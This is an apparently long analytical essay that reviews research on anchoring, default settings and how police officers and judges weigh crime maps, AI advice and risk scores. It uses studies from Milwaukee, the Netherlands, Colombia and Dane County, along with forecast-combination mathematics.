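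Participants then worked with three maps of increasing difficulty. The easiest had clearly separate clusters, the next had clusters with blurred edges, and the hardest had clusters that merged into one another. For each map, participants estimated the smallest and largest number of hotspots it might contain. They were shown a green circle representing the ground one patrol car could cover, and they estimated how many cars the area needed. They also placed five of these circles where they thought patrols would do the most good.

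The agents looked at the major intersections near each hotspot and related them to what they knew about crime there. When planning patrols, community members and technical participants mostly spread the five circles out so that as many neighbourhoods as possible would have some police presence, while the agents put them close together so that officers could quickly help each other. The agents also said that five circles were not enough.

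The study matters to this debate because none of the seven agents changed any settings, although Haque and colleagues had expected them to experiment most. Community members and technical participants generated new maps, and they became less likely to keep the default bandwidth as the maps got harder. When the researchers urged one agent to try another map, the agent replied that the default was okay, because designers usually build such algorithms so that they "will give you some satisfactory outcomes". The agent added that what really mattered was the data going into the algorithm.

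The agents do not seem to have been bored or careless. On a standard workload questionnaire, all three groups found the task fairly demanding, with scores between 30 and 40 out of 100. The agents had the highest average, though their scores varied more. The agents scored between 30 and 49 for performance, which Haque and colleagues read as confidence in their results, and below 10 for frustration. Community members scored lower on performance and higher on frustration, partly because they wanted to compare maps side by side and couldn't. These scores are hard to interpret because the questionnaire multiplies each rating by how much that factor contributed to the workload, so a high performance score may partly mean that doing well mattered to the person.

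Haque and colleagues conclude that the agents relied too heavily on the first information they received and used the map to confirm what they already knew about the city rather than to learn from it. They recommend training officers to weigh a tool's predictions against their own knowledge, and redesigning the tool around police work.

### Analysts who didn't know what the settings did

The agents in Milwaukee heard an explanation of the settings, but many people who make crime maps for a living may never have had one. For *Exploring the Impact of (Not) Changing Default Settings in Algorithmic Crime Mapping*, Haque, Weathington and Guha (2019) interviewed 13 professional crime analysts and six community organisers, mostly from the Milwaukee and Chicago areas. All the analysts had master's degrees and had taken a few courses in applied statistics.

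The interviews were about a different method, k-means clustering. The user chooses a number of clusters, k, and the program picks k starting points. It assigns each crime to the nearest point, moves each point to the middle of its crimes, and repeats this until the points stop moving. The user can also choose how the program measures distance. One analyst had not known that distance could be measured other than in a straight line, and described the job as "I just point and click". Another recognised few of the options on the menu, so used the defaults.

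Some analysts followed their department's custom when choosing the number of clusters. One had learned when he or she started the job that "we always divide the city into five main divisions", including a rich northern shore and two areas with a lot of gang activity.

These choices affect the map. The researchers compared clusters based on straight-line distance with those based on geodesic distance, using an index that runs from 0 (identical) to 1. For thefts divided into five clusters, the index averaged 0.14 but ranged from 0.03 to 0.31, because k-means can give different results from different starting points. Clusters in the crowded city centre changed most.

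The interviews show that trained analysts sometimes keep a default because they don't understand the alternatives. This is a default effect, and anchoring isn't needed to explain it. Haque and colleagues quote individual analysts but don't report how many kept the defaults, so the interviews don't show how common this is. But in a department where analysts make the maps and officers act on them, officers could be acting on default settings that neither group has examined.

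### Is it anchoring?

In the Milwaukee program, the agents started from the same default settings and kept them. The study can't measure an anchoring effect because nobody knows where they would have placed their circles after seeing a smoother map first, or no map at all.

An experienced officer might leave the settings alone for several other reasons. The agent who expected satisfactory outcomes was expressing trust in the people who design such software. That trust may be misplaced, but it isn't obviously a bias. According to the 2019 interview paper, people often treat a default as a recommendation, and keeping it can be rational for someone who trusts the system.

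Curiosity may explain part of the difference between the groups. One technical participant had heard of some of the settings and thought the best way to understand them was to run the program. The agents already knew what a crime map looked like, so they had less to learn from experimenting with it. The groups probably also differed in age, since 29 of the 60 participants were 21 or younger and few of those can have been police officers.

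The controls may also have been wrong for police work. The agents wanted to draw district boundaries, see how different types of crime related to each other and add information from investigations. They also had doubts about the data. One pointed out that some calls about "suspicious" people amount to complaints about a Black person walking past, and that officers must respond anyway. The researchers had fixed the crime data for each map, so changing the kernel or the bandwidth couldn't address this concern.

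Haque and colleagues acknowledge that the program lacked features the agents needed, and suggest that this is why the agents used it only to check what they knew and to support requests for extra patrols. They still conclude that the agents were anchored. Both explanations could be true, but we can't tell from the study how much each contributes. If the missing features were the main cause, adding them would lead the agents to explore without any training against bias.

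### What seven officers can show

A result of zero out of seven sounds more decisive than it is. Suppose that a proportion p of all such officers would change a setting in this situation. The probability that a random sample of seven contains none of them is (1 − p)⁷. The upper end of a 95% confidence interval is the value of p at which this probability falls to 2.5%:

$$(1-p)^7 = 0.025 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx 0.41$$

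So the result is compatible with as many as 41% of officers changing a setting, though it makes it unlikely that most would. This assumes a random sample, but the seven were volunteers from a profession that Haque and colleagues found reluctant to talk to researchers.

They approached about eight police departments in the county and describe officers as busy, short of resources and wary after a history of critical research. They answer the objection about numbers by saying that the seven participants came from various ranks and departments and so gave a comprehensive perspective. That is a fair defence of the interviews, which benefit from a range of views, but it doesn't narrow the interval.

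The hotspot estimates raise a different problem. The main text of the paper reports that the agents greatly overestimated the number of hotspots, while community members and technical participants came much closer to the algorithm's count. The averages in its first appendix don't agree with this:

| Group | Smallest estimate, above the algorithm's count | Largest estimate, above the algorithm's count |
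|---|---|---|
| Community members | 8.8 | 13.6 |
| Technical participants | 15.6 | 21.2 |
| Law enforcement agents | 13.4 | 18.3 |

According to these figures, everyone counted too many hotspots, and the technical participants overcounted more than the police did. The appendix is more likely to be right because it gives numbers. If it is right, overcounting is not unique to police officers, and there is less reason to attribute it to police culture or the nature of police work.

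The right count is also unclear. The number of hotspots on a density map depends on how faint a peak can be and still count, which somebody has to decide. People who had redrawn a map with another bandwidth may also have been counting a different set of peaks.

The agents' high counts fit poorly with the idea that the map dominated their judgement, because someone who simply accepted the map should have produced a count close to the algorithm's. The agents seem to have used the map as background and counted trouble spots they knew from the street. The anchoring interpretation could still be right, since the map displayed no number and the agents might have accepted its general picture while dividing it into smaller pieces. Supporting that claim would require a measure of how closely their decisions followed the map, such as the distance between their circles and its peaks.

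### An experiment with two defaults

A modest change to the Milwaukee study would turn it into a test of anchoring. Half the officers, chosen at random, would start with a bandwidth of 0.005 and the other half with 0.01, and all of them could change it. They would then place the same five circles on a plain street map. A control group would place the circles before seeing any hotspots.

The default would affect patrols if officers' circles followed the peaks of the first map they saw, but not if officers put their circles in much the same places whichever map came first, even if nobody changed the settings. The officers who did change the bandwidth would be especially informative. If their final setting or their circles still depended on the bandwidth they started with, the reason could not simply be that they had left the default alone.

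The researchers could also separate anchoring from trust by telling some officers that an experienced analyst had chosen the starting bandwidth, and others that the program had picked it at random.

Such a study would need far more than seven officers. If the effect were as large as the corrected estimate for high versus low anchors in the legal studies (d = 0.62), about 85 officers would give an 80% chance of detecting it. The additional groups would require more. Experiments in the Netherlands and Colombia have recruited more than that, so recruiting enough officers is possible.

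### Dutch officers and unwelcome advice

The Dutch experiment, reported by Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen in *Just like I thought* (2023), looked at what happens when a tool contradicts an officer's professional judgement. In it, 124 police officers completed a total of 294 short scenarios about a burglary, a cash-machine robbery or a stabbing. In each scenario, the officer had to choose which of two places to go to so as to cut off the suspects' escape. A mock AI system, modelled on one the Dutch police were developing, recommended one of the two.

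The researchers had first asked other officers which place made professional sense. Cash-machine robbers, for example, almost always leave by motorway in fast cars, so only the place near the motorway fitted police experience. The recommendation randomly matched police experience in some scenarios and contradicted it in others. A short explanation accompanied it about half the time, also at random.

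Officers rated their trust in the recommendation on a scale from 1 to 7. When the recommendation matched police experience, average trust was 5.26 without an explanation and 5.25 with one. When it didn't match, the averages were 4.73 and 4.98. Overall, officers trusted matching recommendations more by 0.38 points (95% confidence interval 0.13 to 0.62), while explanations had no statistically significant effect on trust. Each extra point of trust was associated with about 28% higher odds of following the recommendation.

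Officers in the study by Selten and colleagues trusted advice that conflicted with their own judgement less than advice that confirmed it, by about a third of a standard deviation. Their average trust in conflicting advice was still well above the midpoint of the scale. These averages support a weaker claim than the study's conclusion that officers trust only recommendations that confirm what they already thought, and so are more prone to confirmation bias than to automation bias. Trusting conflicting advice somewhat less is also sensible if officers have good reason to believe that robbers use the motorway.

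The original design included officers who received no recommendation, but Selten and colleagues left them out of the analysis because that group couldn't test any of their registered hypotheses. That group matters most for studying anchoring. If, for example, 90% of officers had chosen the place near the motorway without advice, but only 70% had done so when the system recommended the other place, the recommendation would have changed the choice of one officer in five, however little they said they trusted it. Without that comparison, the trust ratings can't show whether the advice changed officers' choices.

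In a later Dutch study, Mehrotra, van Delden and colleagues (2025), in *Even explanations will not help in trusting [this] fundamentally biased system*, asked 12 retired police officers and 180 laypeople to read investigation notes and choose a hotspot to patrol before they saw an AI assistant's choice. Participants then made a final decision. They did this eight times, and the researchers set the assistant to be right in four of the rounds. Some participants saw no explanation of its choice, and others saw one in words, pictures or both.

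No type of explanation helped people to follow the assistant when it was right and reject it when it was wrong. Half of the retired officers wrote that they had followed their own reasoning first and only then looked at the recommendation. Among the laypeople, 12 said that they went along with the assistant when an explanation was hard to follow. Only three retired officers saw each type of explanation, too few to compare the types among police. Their responses do suggest that some officers treat a tool's output as a second opinion, at least when they are asked for their own opinion first.

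### Colombian captains and unreported crime

Every hotspot map depends on officers remembering that recorded crime is only part of all crime. The largest of these police experiments tested whether they do. In *Mislearning from Selected Crime Data*, a preliminary draft, González, De Martini and colleagues (2026) worked with 182 captains of the National Police of Colombia who were training for promotion. The captains had 14 years' service on average, and a quarter had just been commanding stations.

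In each round, a captain saw the number of reported crimes in two invented neighbourhoods, along with each neighbourhood's reporting rate, the percentage of crimes that residents report. The captain then had to say which neighbourhood had more crime in total. Dividing the number of reports by the reporting rate gives the total. If one neighbourhood has 60 reports and a rate of 50%, and the other has 30 reports and a rate of 20%, the totals are 120 and 150, so the neighbourhood with fewer reports has more crime. The captains had a minute for each answer, an on-screen calculator and a chance to win $5.

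The captains correctly identified the neighbourhood with more crime 77% of the time when it also had more reports, but only 41% of the time, worse than guessing, when differences in reporting rates meant it had fewer. Captains who answered all the arithmetic questions correctly made the same mistake, though less often. When captains could choose one more fact to see alongside the number of reports, 36% chose something other than the reporting rate. The captains who most doubted the reliability of crime reports showed little or no sign of the error.

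González and colleagues call the captains' error selection neglect, meaning that people treat a selected sample as if it were complete. This describes what they measured better than anchoring, in which the captains would have started from the report count and adjusted too little. The screen showed both numbers together, nobody saw a different count for the same case, and the captains answered by choosing between two places.

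The last six rounds of the experiment bear more directly on the question of first inputs. In these rounds, two groups of captains saw a golden halo around the neighbourhood that an algorithm recommended. One group's algorithm adjusted for reporting rates, while the other's used only the raw reports, and the captains knew which kind they had. A third group saw no recommendation.

The algorithm that adjusted for reporting rates did not significantly improve accuracy in the rounds where the adjustment mattered. Captains who had been making the error before the recommendations began overrode it in 69% of those rounds. They overrode the algorithm that shared their error in only 18%. Captains who had mostly avoided the error did the reverse. (A second passage in the draft puts the two figures at 68% and 20%.)

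If the first output on a screen strongly influenced officers, the halo should have moved the error-prone captains toward the right answer. These captains had earlier got fewer than a third of such rounds right without help, and they rejected the algorithm's correct recommendations about as often as they had been wrong on their own. The recommendations seem to have had little influence on them.

These override rates warrant some caution. The draft's tables cover 155 captains, but 55 of them saw no recommendation, so each percentage is based on only about 25 captains. Both algorithms also included some deliberate noise, so overriding one was occasionally correct. The design also changed between plan and draft. The AEA RCT Registry's *Selection Neglect in Policing Decisions* (2025) describes 15 decisions in the second part, with recommendations in the last seven, while the draft reports 12,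 with recommendations in the last six.

The Colombian and Dutch results suggest that the Milwaukee agents may instead have kept the first map because it agreed with what they knew, and might have objected to one that didn't. One agent recalled that packets of predictive information sometimes conflicted with what the team knew from working in the neighbourhoods. If every officer in a study sees the same plausible map, the study can't show whether they accept it because they saw it first or because it looks right.

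This matters because a plausible map can be wrong. In Colombia, residents report about 43% of crimes in Bogotá and 22% in rural areas. KDE applied to those reports would give a place in Bogotá about twice the density of a rural place with the same amount of crime. The algorithm that used raw reports made the same error, and the error-prone captains rarely overrode it.

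## The view that moving toward a tool's output is reasonable

A risk score or hotspot map can be wrong and still be more informative than a guess. The risk tools that courts use generally predict better than chance, so a judge who ignores a score discards useful information. If moving toward the score makes the judge more accurate, "anchoring" is a misleading name because it implies an error. Whether the judge has made an error depends on how far they should have moved.

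### The best weight for two estimates

Suppose that an officer estimates the chance that a defendant will miss a court date and then sees a tool's estimate. Both estimates are unbiased, meaning that their errors average out to zero. The errors are also independent, so the officer's mistake in a case reveals nothing about the tool's. If the officer gives the tool's estimate a weight of w and their own a weight of 1 − w, the combined answer has an error variance (average squared error) of

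$$V(w) = (1-w)^2\,\sigma_{\text{own}}^2 + w^2\,\sigma_{\text{tool}}^2$$

Here σ is the standard deviation of each estimate's errors. The variance is smallest where its slope is zero:

$$-2(1-w)\,\sigma_{\text{own}}^2 + 2w\,\sigma_{\text{tool}}^2 = 0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad w^* = \frac{\sigma_{\text{own}}^2}{\sigma_{\text{own}}^2+\sigma_{\text{tool}}^2}$$

The best weight for the tool is therefore the officer's own error variance divided by the sum of both variances. Say the officer's estimate is 30%, with a standard deviation of 20 points, and the tool's is 50%, with a standard deviation of 10. The weight is 400/(400 + 100), or 0.8, and the best answer is 30 + 0.8 × 20 = 46%. Other weights give larger errors:

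| Weight on the tool | Officer's answer | Standard deviation of the error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (ignore it) | 30% | 20.0 points |
| 0.3 | 36% | 14.3 points |
| 0.5 | 40% | 11.2 points |
| 0.8 | 46% | 8.9 points |
| 1 (adopt it) | 50% | 10.0 points |

This way of combining estimates goes back to Bates and Granger's 1969 work on forecasting. The review *Forecast combinations* (2022) explains that a combined forecast with the best weights never has a larger error variance than the best single forecast it includes.

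### Weight of advice and the anchoring index

Researchers who study advice ask people for an estimate, show them someone else's, and let them revise. They then calculate the weight of advice:

$$\text{weight of advice} = \frac{\text{final estimate} - \text{first estimate}}{\text{advice} - \text{first estimate}}$$

*Decline, Adopt, or Compromise* (Himmelstein and Budescu, 2022) gives an example of a person who first says 150, sees advice of 163 and revises to 155. That person's weight of advice is 5/13, or 0.38. The officer who moved from 30% to 46% has a weight of 0.8.

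The anchoring index compares groups who saw different anchors, so nobody has to give a first estimate. Suppose one group of officers sees a score of 50% and another sees 70%. All of them would have said 30% unaided, and they give the tool a weight of 0.8. The groups then answer 46% and 62%, and the index is 16/20, or 0.8. That is more than twice the 0.36 found among German judges in 2001, even though every officer has used the score correctly.

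An anchoring index therefore can't show bias by itself. The right weight for a number from a wheel of fortune is zero. If a correct sentence exists, an index of 0.36 would be right for a prosecutor's demand whose typical error was about a third larger than the judge's own. A trained prosecutor's demand might be that accurate, but a computer science student's is unlikely to be.

*The Measurement of Individual Differences in Cognitive Biases* describes a test of anchoring bias that uses the same ratio as the weight of advice. People estimate a quantity, such as the number of babies born in France each day, compare it with an anchor, and estimate again. The anchor is their first answer multiplied by a preset number between 0.2 and 1.8. Moving toward the anchor counts as a bias because it contains no new information about the quantity.

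People usually move too little toward real advice. *Advice taking when the stakes are high* (2025) cites an early review that put the typical weight on advice at 0.2 to 0.3 and a recent meta-analysis that found an average of 0.39. The right weight for an equally good and independent adviser is 0.5. These averages may combine very different responses, since Himmelstein and Budescu model people as declining the advice, adopting it or compromising. An average of 0.3 could come from three people in ten adopting the advice and the other seven ignoring it.

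### A dispute over reliance on AI predictions

Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Deciding Fast and Slow*, treat too much reliance on an AI's output as anchoring. In their model, a person combines three things: the evidence they see themselves, the AI's prediction, and their prior beliefs. Leaving out possible distortions of the other two, the odds that the person arrives at are

$$\text{final odds} = \text{prior odds} \times \text{weight of own evidence} \times (\text{weight of AI prediction})^{\beta}$$

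A rational person has a β of 1, and anchoring bias means a β above 1. Rastogi and colleagues measured how often people agreed with the AI rather than estimating β, reasoning that agreement rises with β.

In their first experiment, 47 online workers predicted whether students would pass or fail a class. The researchers told them that the AI was 85% accurate and chose 15 practice cases in which it was. In the 36 test cases, the researchers reversed eight correct predictions, so the AI was right only 58.3% of the time. The workers rejected 67% of the reversed predictions when they had 25 seconds per case, compared with 48% when they had 10 seconds. They rejected only about a tenth of the other predictions.

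A second experiment, with 479 workers, included a group who saw no AI predictions. The researchers trained a weaker AI on seven facts about each student and showed the workers ten, so the workers had information the AI lacked. Unaided workers were right 61.9% of the time and the AI 60%. The groups with AI help were right between 61% and 61.9% of the time. When the AI was wrong, workers who had seen its prediction did clearly worse than those who hadn't, which Rastogi and colleagues took as evidence of anchoring.

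The behavioural economist Collins (2025), in *Is following AI advice “anchoring bias”?*, objects that the workers were responding sensibly to what the researchers had told them. Anyone who uses a good but imperfect source will sometimes be misled by it, and could avoid this only by ignoring it. Collins also points out that people with AI help did better than unaided people when the AI was right.

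Rastogi and colleagues' own model supports this objection. Take a worker who is 70% sure that a student will pass when the AI predicts a fail. If the worker believes that the AI is right 85% of the time, the odds of failing are

$$\frac{30}{70} \times \frac{85}{15} \approx 2.4$$

With β at exactly 1, the worker should switch to "fail". If the worker had known that the AI was right only 60% of the time, the odds would have been about 0.64, and the worker should have stuck with "pass". It is therefore impossible to tell from the agreement rates whether workers were biased or believed a false accuracy figure. Rastogi and colleagues argue that the false figure is realistic, because a tool may perform worse on new cases than on the cases used to build it. That seems right, but then the fault lies with whoever quotes the old figure, and training officers to resist anchors would not correct that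 figure.

One result from Rastogi and colleagues counts against Collins. When the AI was wrong and had low confidence, unaided workers were right 61.8% of the time. Workers with AI help were right 36% to 38% of the time, but this rose to 43.8% if they were also told that the AI's confidence was low and had more time for those cases. This gain came without a significant loss elsewhere, so people can learn to follow a tool more selectively. However, the gain was too small to improve overall accuracy by more than chance could explain.

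Collins thinks people usually rely on tools too little, and supports this with data from an earlier experiment by Dietvorst and colleagues. People who chose to use a forecasting model and could then change ten of its forecasts made those forecasts less accurate. Collins also cites a meta-analysis of 106 studies in which people working with AI usually did worse than the better of the two alone. That finding is weaker support, because a team can also do worse when a skilled person follows a poor tool.

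### When people know the advice is useless

If moving toward advice is always a reasonable response to information, people should stop doing it when they know the advice contains none. In *On the inability to ignore useless advice*, Schultze, Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt (2017) told participants in four experiments that the advice was useless. Participants still moved toward it, even after the researchers accounted for how much participants intended to use it.

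In *Advice taking under uncertainty*, Hütter and Fiedler (2019) presented the same numbers either as advice or as arbitrary anchors. In four experiments, people gave the anchors less weight than the advice, but the anchors still shifted their answers.

People therefore seem to weigh a source partly by its quality but also to be pulled toward its output regardless of quality, which supports part of each view. If officers would otherwise underuse a good tool, this extra pull may bring them closer to giving it the right weight. With a bad tool the pull only does harm, and telling officers that the tool is bad won't remove all of it.

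### A shared reference point

Moving toward a common score can also make judges more consistent. If their unaided estimates have a standard deviation of 20 points and each judge gives the score a weight of 0.8, the standard deviation falls to 4. A defendant's treatment then depends less on which judge hears the case. Some people would value this even if average accuracy stayed the same, since unequal treatment of similar defendants is itself unfair.

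Evidence also suggests that greater consistency would improve decisions. In *Man and Machine*, a review of research on risk assessment, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) describe a bail study by Kleinberg and colleagues. Judges released defendants with a predicted risk of 75% at nearly the same rate as those with a risk of 48%. Stricter judges jailed additional people from across the range of risk instead of starting with the riskiest. A model the researchers trained only to predict the judges' decisions would have reduced crime more than the judges did, presumably because it left out their case-by-case inconsistencies.

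But the calculation assumes everyone moves the same share of the way toward the tool's output. Suppose judges' own estimates average 30% with a standard deviation of 5 points, and the tool says 50%. If half the judges adopt that figure and half ignore it, the standard deviation rises to about 10.6 points. Imhoff and Nickolaus found something similar when the two sides' sentencing demands were far apart. A score can therefore make decisions less consistent if judges disagree about whether to use it.

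Consistency can also spread an error. Judges who err independently will be too harsh in some cases and too lenient in others. But if judges give a tool's estimate a weight of 0.8, a tool that overstates one group's risk by 10 points raises their estimates for everyone in that group by 8 points. Defenders of the tools can reply that a repeated error is easier to find and correct than hundreds of scattered ones, which is true if somebody checks and the error shows up in the data.

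### When further thought costs too much

Resource-rational accounts, on which it can be sensible to stop adjusting early, defend even some movement toward uninformative anchors. In the model that Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths developed, early steps away from the anchor remove much of the error and later ones remove less, while each step takes equally long. If the anchor is d points from the person's best answer, a fraction r of the remaining distance survives each step, and a step costs as much as c points of error, the total cost after t steps is roughly

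$$C(t) = d\,r^t + c\,t$$

With d = 20, r = 0.8 and c = 1, the best stopping point is seven steps, because the next step would reduce the error by less than one point. The answer is then still about 4 points from the one that unlimited thought would produce. If errors matter five times as much, the best stopping point is 14 steps, and less than one point of the anchor's effect remains.

The bus-arrival experiments by Lieder, Griffiths and colleagues (2017) fit this prediction, whether the anchor came from the experimenter or the participants. The time-pressure studies by Röseler and colleagues are harder to reconcile with the model. Their argument against one-way adjustment is less of a problem, because Lieder and Griffiths allow adjustments in either direction.

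The account is hard to apply to criminal justice because the effort and the errors fall on different people. A judge with forty cases saves time by stopping early, while the defendant spends the extra months in prison. Stopping may be rational for the judge even if it does more harm than good overall. A defender of the account can answer that court time is scarce and other defendants are waiting, which would justify some shortcuts in minor cases. It would justify few in serious ones, where judges should keep adjusting even under the model.

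### Counting the same facts twice

The weighting formula assumed that the officer and the tool make independent errors, but both often rely on the same criminal record. Suppose that 30% of all defendants reoffend, but 50% of those with a previous conviction do. A judge who notices the conviction estimates 50%, and a tool that uses it gives 50% as well. If the judge treats the score as fresh evidence and raises the estimate again by the same factor, the odds are

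$$\frac{30}{70} \times \frac{7}{3} \times \frac{7}{3} = \frac{7}{3}$$

This is a risk of 70%, although nothing in the case supports a figure above 50%.

For a weighted average, the effect of overlap is less obvious. If the two errors have a correlation of ρ, the best weight on the tool becomes

$$w^* = \frac{\sigma_{\text{own}}^2 - \rho\,\sigma_{\text{own}}\sigma_{\text{tool}}}{\sigma_{\text{own}}^2+\sigma_{\text{tool}}^2-2\rho\,\sigma_{\text{own}}\sigma_{\text{tool}}}$$

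With the earlier standard deviations of 20 and 10, a correlation of 0.5 raises the best weight on the tool from 0.8 to 1. The officer's estimate then adds nothing, so the officer should adopt the score. If the officer had the smaller error instead, the best weight on the tool would fall to 0. Overlap is therefore a reason to rely on the better source and to be less confident in the combined estimate.

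*Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* also shows that the value of each further source can fall very quickly when the sources' errors are correlated. If the sources are equally accurate and the errors of every pair have a correlation of 0.5, no number of them can be more informative than two independent ones. A score, a prosecutor's recommendation and a pretrial report could all rest largely on one criminal record, even though they may look like three separate opinions.

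The best evidence that experts neglect this comes from medicine. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) asked 227 radiologists to assess chest X-rays with and without an AI's predictions, and with and without the patient's clinical history. Although the AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, seeing its predictions did not improve their average performance. Their performance did improve when they saw the clinical history, which the AI lacked.

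Agarwal and colleagues' analysis suggests that the radiologists made two errors. They gave the AI's prediction too little weight, and they treated it as independent of their own reading although both came from the same image. If they had made only the first error, the AI would still have helped. The second error made the AI harmful in some cases, and its predictions tended to lower accuracy when it was uncertain. Neither "too much anchoring" nor "too little" describes these errors well. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that either the radiologist or the AI should usually decide alone.

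Supporters of decision aids can accept all this and propose that the tool handle the recorded facts while the judge adjusts only for facts the tool lacks. That would avoid counting the same facts twice, but the judge would have to know which facts the tool uses and be able to set them aside.

### When nobody knows the tool's error

An officer can't calculate the best weight to give a tool's output without knowing how large the tool's errors are. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that validation studies usually measure how well a tool ranks people by risk. Few report calibration, which is whether about 10% of the people given a 10% risk reoffend. A tool could rank everyone correctly and still overstate every risk by 20 percentage points.

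A tool's error may also differ between groups. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a review of 11 studies that found broadly similar accuracy across racial and ethnic groups, though three of the studies found lower accuracy for defendants of colour. Suppose that a tool's errors have a standard deviation of 10 points for one group and 30 for another, while the officer's errors have a standard deviation of 20 for both. The best weight on the tool's output is then 0.8 for the first group and about 0.31 for the second. If the officer uses 0.8 for everyone, the standard deviation of the errors for the second group is about 24 points, compared with 20 if the officer worked unaided.

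One reply is that judges' own errors are also unknown and may also differ between groups. Another is that a person can do well without precise weights. Kim, Byun and colleagues (2026), in *Downside-Controlled Online Forecast Combination under Delayed and Revised Outcomes*, note that weights estimated from past errors often do worse than an equal average. If errors are unbiased and independent, moving halfway beats ignoring the tool whenever

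$$\frac{\sigma_{\text{own}}^2+\sigma_{\text{tool}}^2}{4} < \sigma_{\text{own}}^2 \quad\Rightarrow\quad \sigma_{\text{tool}} < 1.73\,\sigma_{\text{own}}$$

In the example, moving halfway gives a standard deviation of about 11 points for the first group and 18 for the second, both better than 20. This is a good argument for taking an imperfect tool seriously. It doesn't apply to a tool that consistently overstates one group's risk, because the formula assumes no such bias.

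### When the tool predicts something else

A weighted average makes sense only if both numbers estimate the same quantity. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi point out that researchers usually measure reoffending by new arrests or convictions, which miss unreported crimes and depend on police resources. Suppose 40% of people in each of two neighbourhoods commit one new offence, and police make an arrest for half of those offences in one neighbourhood and a quarter in the other. A perfectly accurate rearrest score would be 20% in the first and 10% in the second, and moving toward it would make a judge's estimate of reoffending worse.

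A risk score covers less of the judge's decision at sentencing, because judges must also consider retribution and deterrence. Even a perfect forecast of reoffending can't determine how many months a burglary deserves. The tool's designer also has to decide whether a 35% risk counts as "high", and a judge who moves toward that label accepts the designer's view of how many people it is worth jailing unnecessarily to prevent one crime.

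Defenders can reply that some legal questions are narrower. The bail judges in Kleinberg and colleagues' study had to consider only the risk of flight or rearrest, and court records show fairly reliably who failed to appear. The case for moving toward a score is much stronger in bail decisions than in sentencing.

### One output among several

The Milwaukee program could draw 48 maps from the same crimes. The crime records were informative, but the choice of the first map may have been arbitrary, and an officer who moves toward that map is influenced by both. If changing the settings shifts a tool's estimate with a standard deviation of 15 points, and the tool's ordinary error has a standard deviation of 10, its total error variance is 100 + 225 = 325. For an officer whose own error has a standard deviation of 20, the best weight to give the tool's estimate then falls from 0.8 to about 0.55.

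The Milwaukee agent was right to give the default more weight than the alternatives if the designers had tested the settings against later crimes, but not if they had kept a value that came with the software. An officer who sees only one map can't tell which they did.

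## The view that judges go their own way: field studies of risk scores

The researchers discussed so far assume that people move toward a first number or a tool's output, and mostly disagree about whether they should. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi are less sure that people do move. After reviewing research on risk scores in criminal courts, they conclude that the tools have so far had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing, that judges often override them, and that the evidence doesn't suggest over-reliance. If they are right, agencies worried that judges will accept a score without scrutiny may have more reason to worry that judges will ignore it.

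Whether the effect of risk tools is modest depends partly on which studies one trusts. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a meta-analysis of 22 observational studies by Viljoen and colleagues, in which courts that used risk tools had lower odds of incarcerating people (an odds ratio of 0.63). They call this a small reduction, but it would lower an incarceration rate of 50% to 39%. A better reason to discount the result is that Viljoen and colleagues rated more than half of the studies as having a serious risk of bias. Many compare decisions before and after a court adopted a tool, and courts often adopt tools as part of a wider reform. The few studies with stronger designs therefore deserve most of the weight.

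### A trial with and without the score

In Dane County, Wisconsin, a judge at a first hearing decides whether an arrested person must deposit cash bail or can leave on a signature bond, which requires no money. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues analysed 1,891 of these decisions in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024). The decisions came from a randomised trial of the Public Safety Assessment, a tool that uses age and criminal history to score the risk that a person will miss a court date, commit a new crime or commit a new violent crime. A fixed formula turns the scores into a recommendation of cash bail or a signature bond. The judge received the scores and recommendation in a random half of the cases. For the other half, the researchers worked out what the tool would have recommended.

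By the trial's own counts, judges' decisions matched the score's recommendation in 75.5% of cases when they had the score and in 69.9% when they did not. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that judges who had the score followed it 70% of the time, but that is roughly the match rate for cases decided without it.

The tool can't have caused agreement in cases where the judge never saw its recommendation. The judge's decisions often match the tool's recommendations because both are based on many of the same facts and both usually favour release. Even if the two were unrelated, they would have matched in about 57% of cases. Showing the score reduced disagreement from 30.1% of cases to 24.5%, a drop of 5.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval roughly 2 to 10), or about a fifth of the disagreements.

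The overall rate of cash bail barely changed, which makes the score look irrelevant. Splitting the cases by recommendation gives a different picture:

| Tool's recommendation | Cash bail, score withheld | Cash bail, score shown |
|---|---|---|
| Cash bail | 43% (149 of 344) | 52% (173 of 335) |
| Signature bond | 15% (89 of 599) | 11% (70 of 613) |
| All cases | 25.2% (238 of 943) | 25.6% (243 of 948) |

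The judge became harsher where the tool advised cash bail and seemed to become slightly more lenient where it advised release, though chance could explain this smaller change. Because the tool advised release more often, the two changes cancelled out in the average. Anchoring would produce this pattern, but so would a sensible judge giving the tool a little weight. An unchanged average is therefore poor evidence that judges ignore a score.

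The trial may also understate the tool's influence, because the same judge decided cases with and without the score. The judge may have learned from the scored cases how the tool weighs a missed court date, for example, and applied that to the unscored cases.

*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020), an earlier analysis of the same trial, also found little overall effect. It found some signs that the score made decisions more lenient for women at every level of risk and stricter for men the tool rated as risky. Both analyses use interim data, so the final figures may differ.

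### Mistakes that nobody can see

A change in judges' decisions matters most if it makes them better or worse, but this is hard to establish. The data can show that a released person committed a crime, but not that a jailed person would have caused no trouble, because nobody can observe what that person would have done outside. Researchers call this the selective-label problem because the judge's own decisions determine which outcomes the data contain. Jailed people might have behaved differently from released people with the same record, since judges also respond to things that no database holds, such as threats or signs of remorse.

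A randomised trial gets round part of the problem. In Dane County, the mistake that leaves no record is imposing cash bail on somebody who would have behaved on a signature bond. The number of these mistakes is

$$\text{needless bail} = \text{people who would behave} - \text{people released who behaved}$$

Nobody knows the first number on the right, but random assignment makes it about the same with and without the score, so it cancels when the two are compared. Suppose each half of a trial has 1,000 cases. When the judge has no score, 560 people leave on a signature bond and behave, compared with 580 when the judge has one. If 700 people in each half would behave, the score reduces needless bail from 140 cases to 120. If the true number is 750, the score still prevents 20 mistakes, reducing needless bail from 190 cases to 170.

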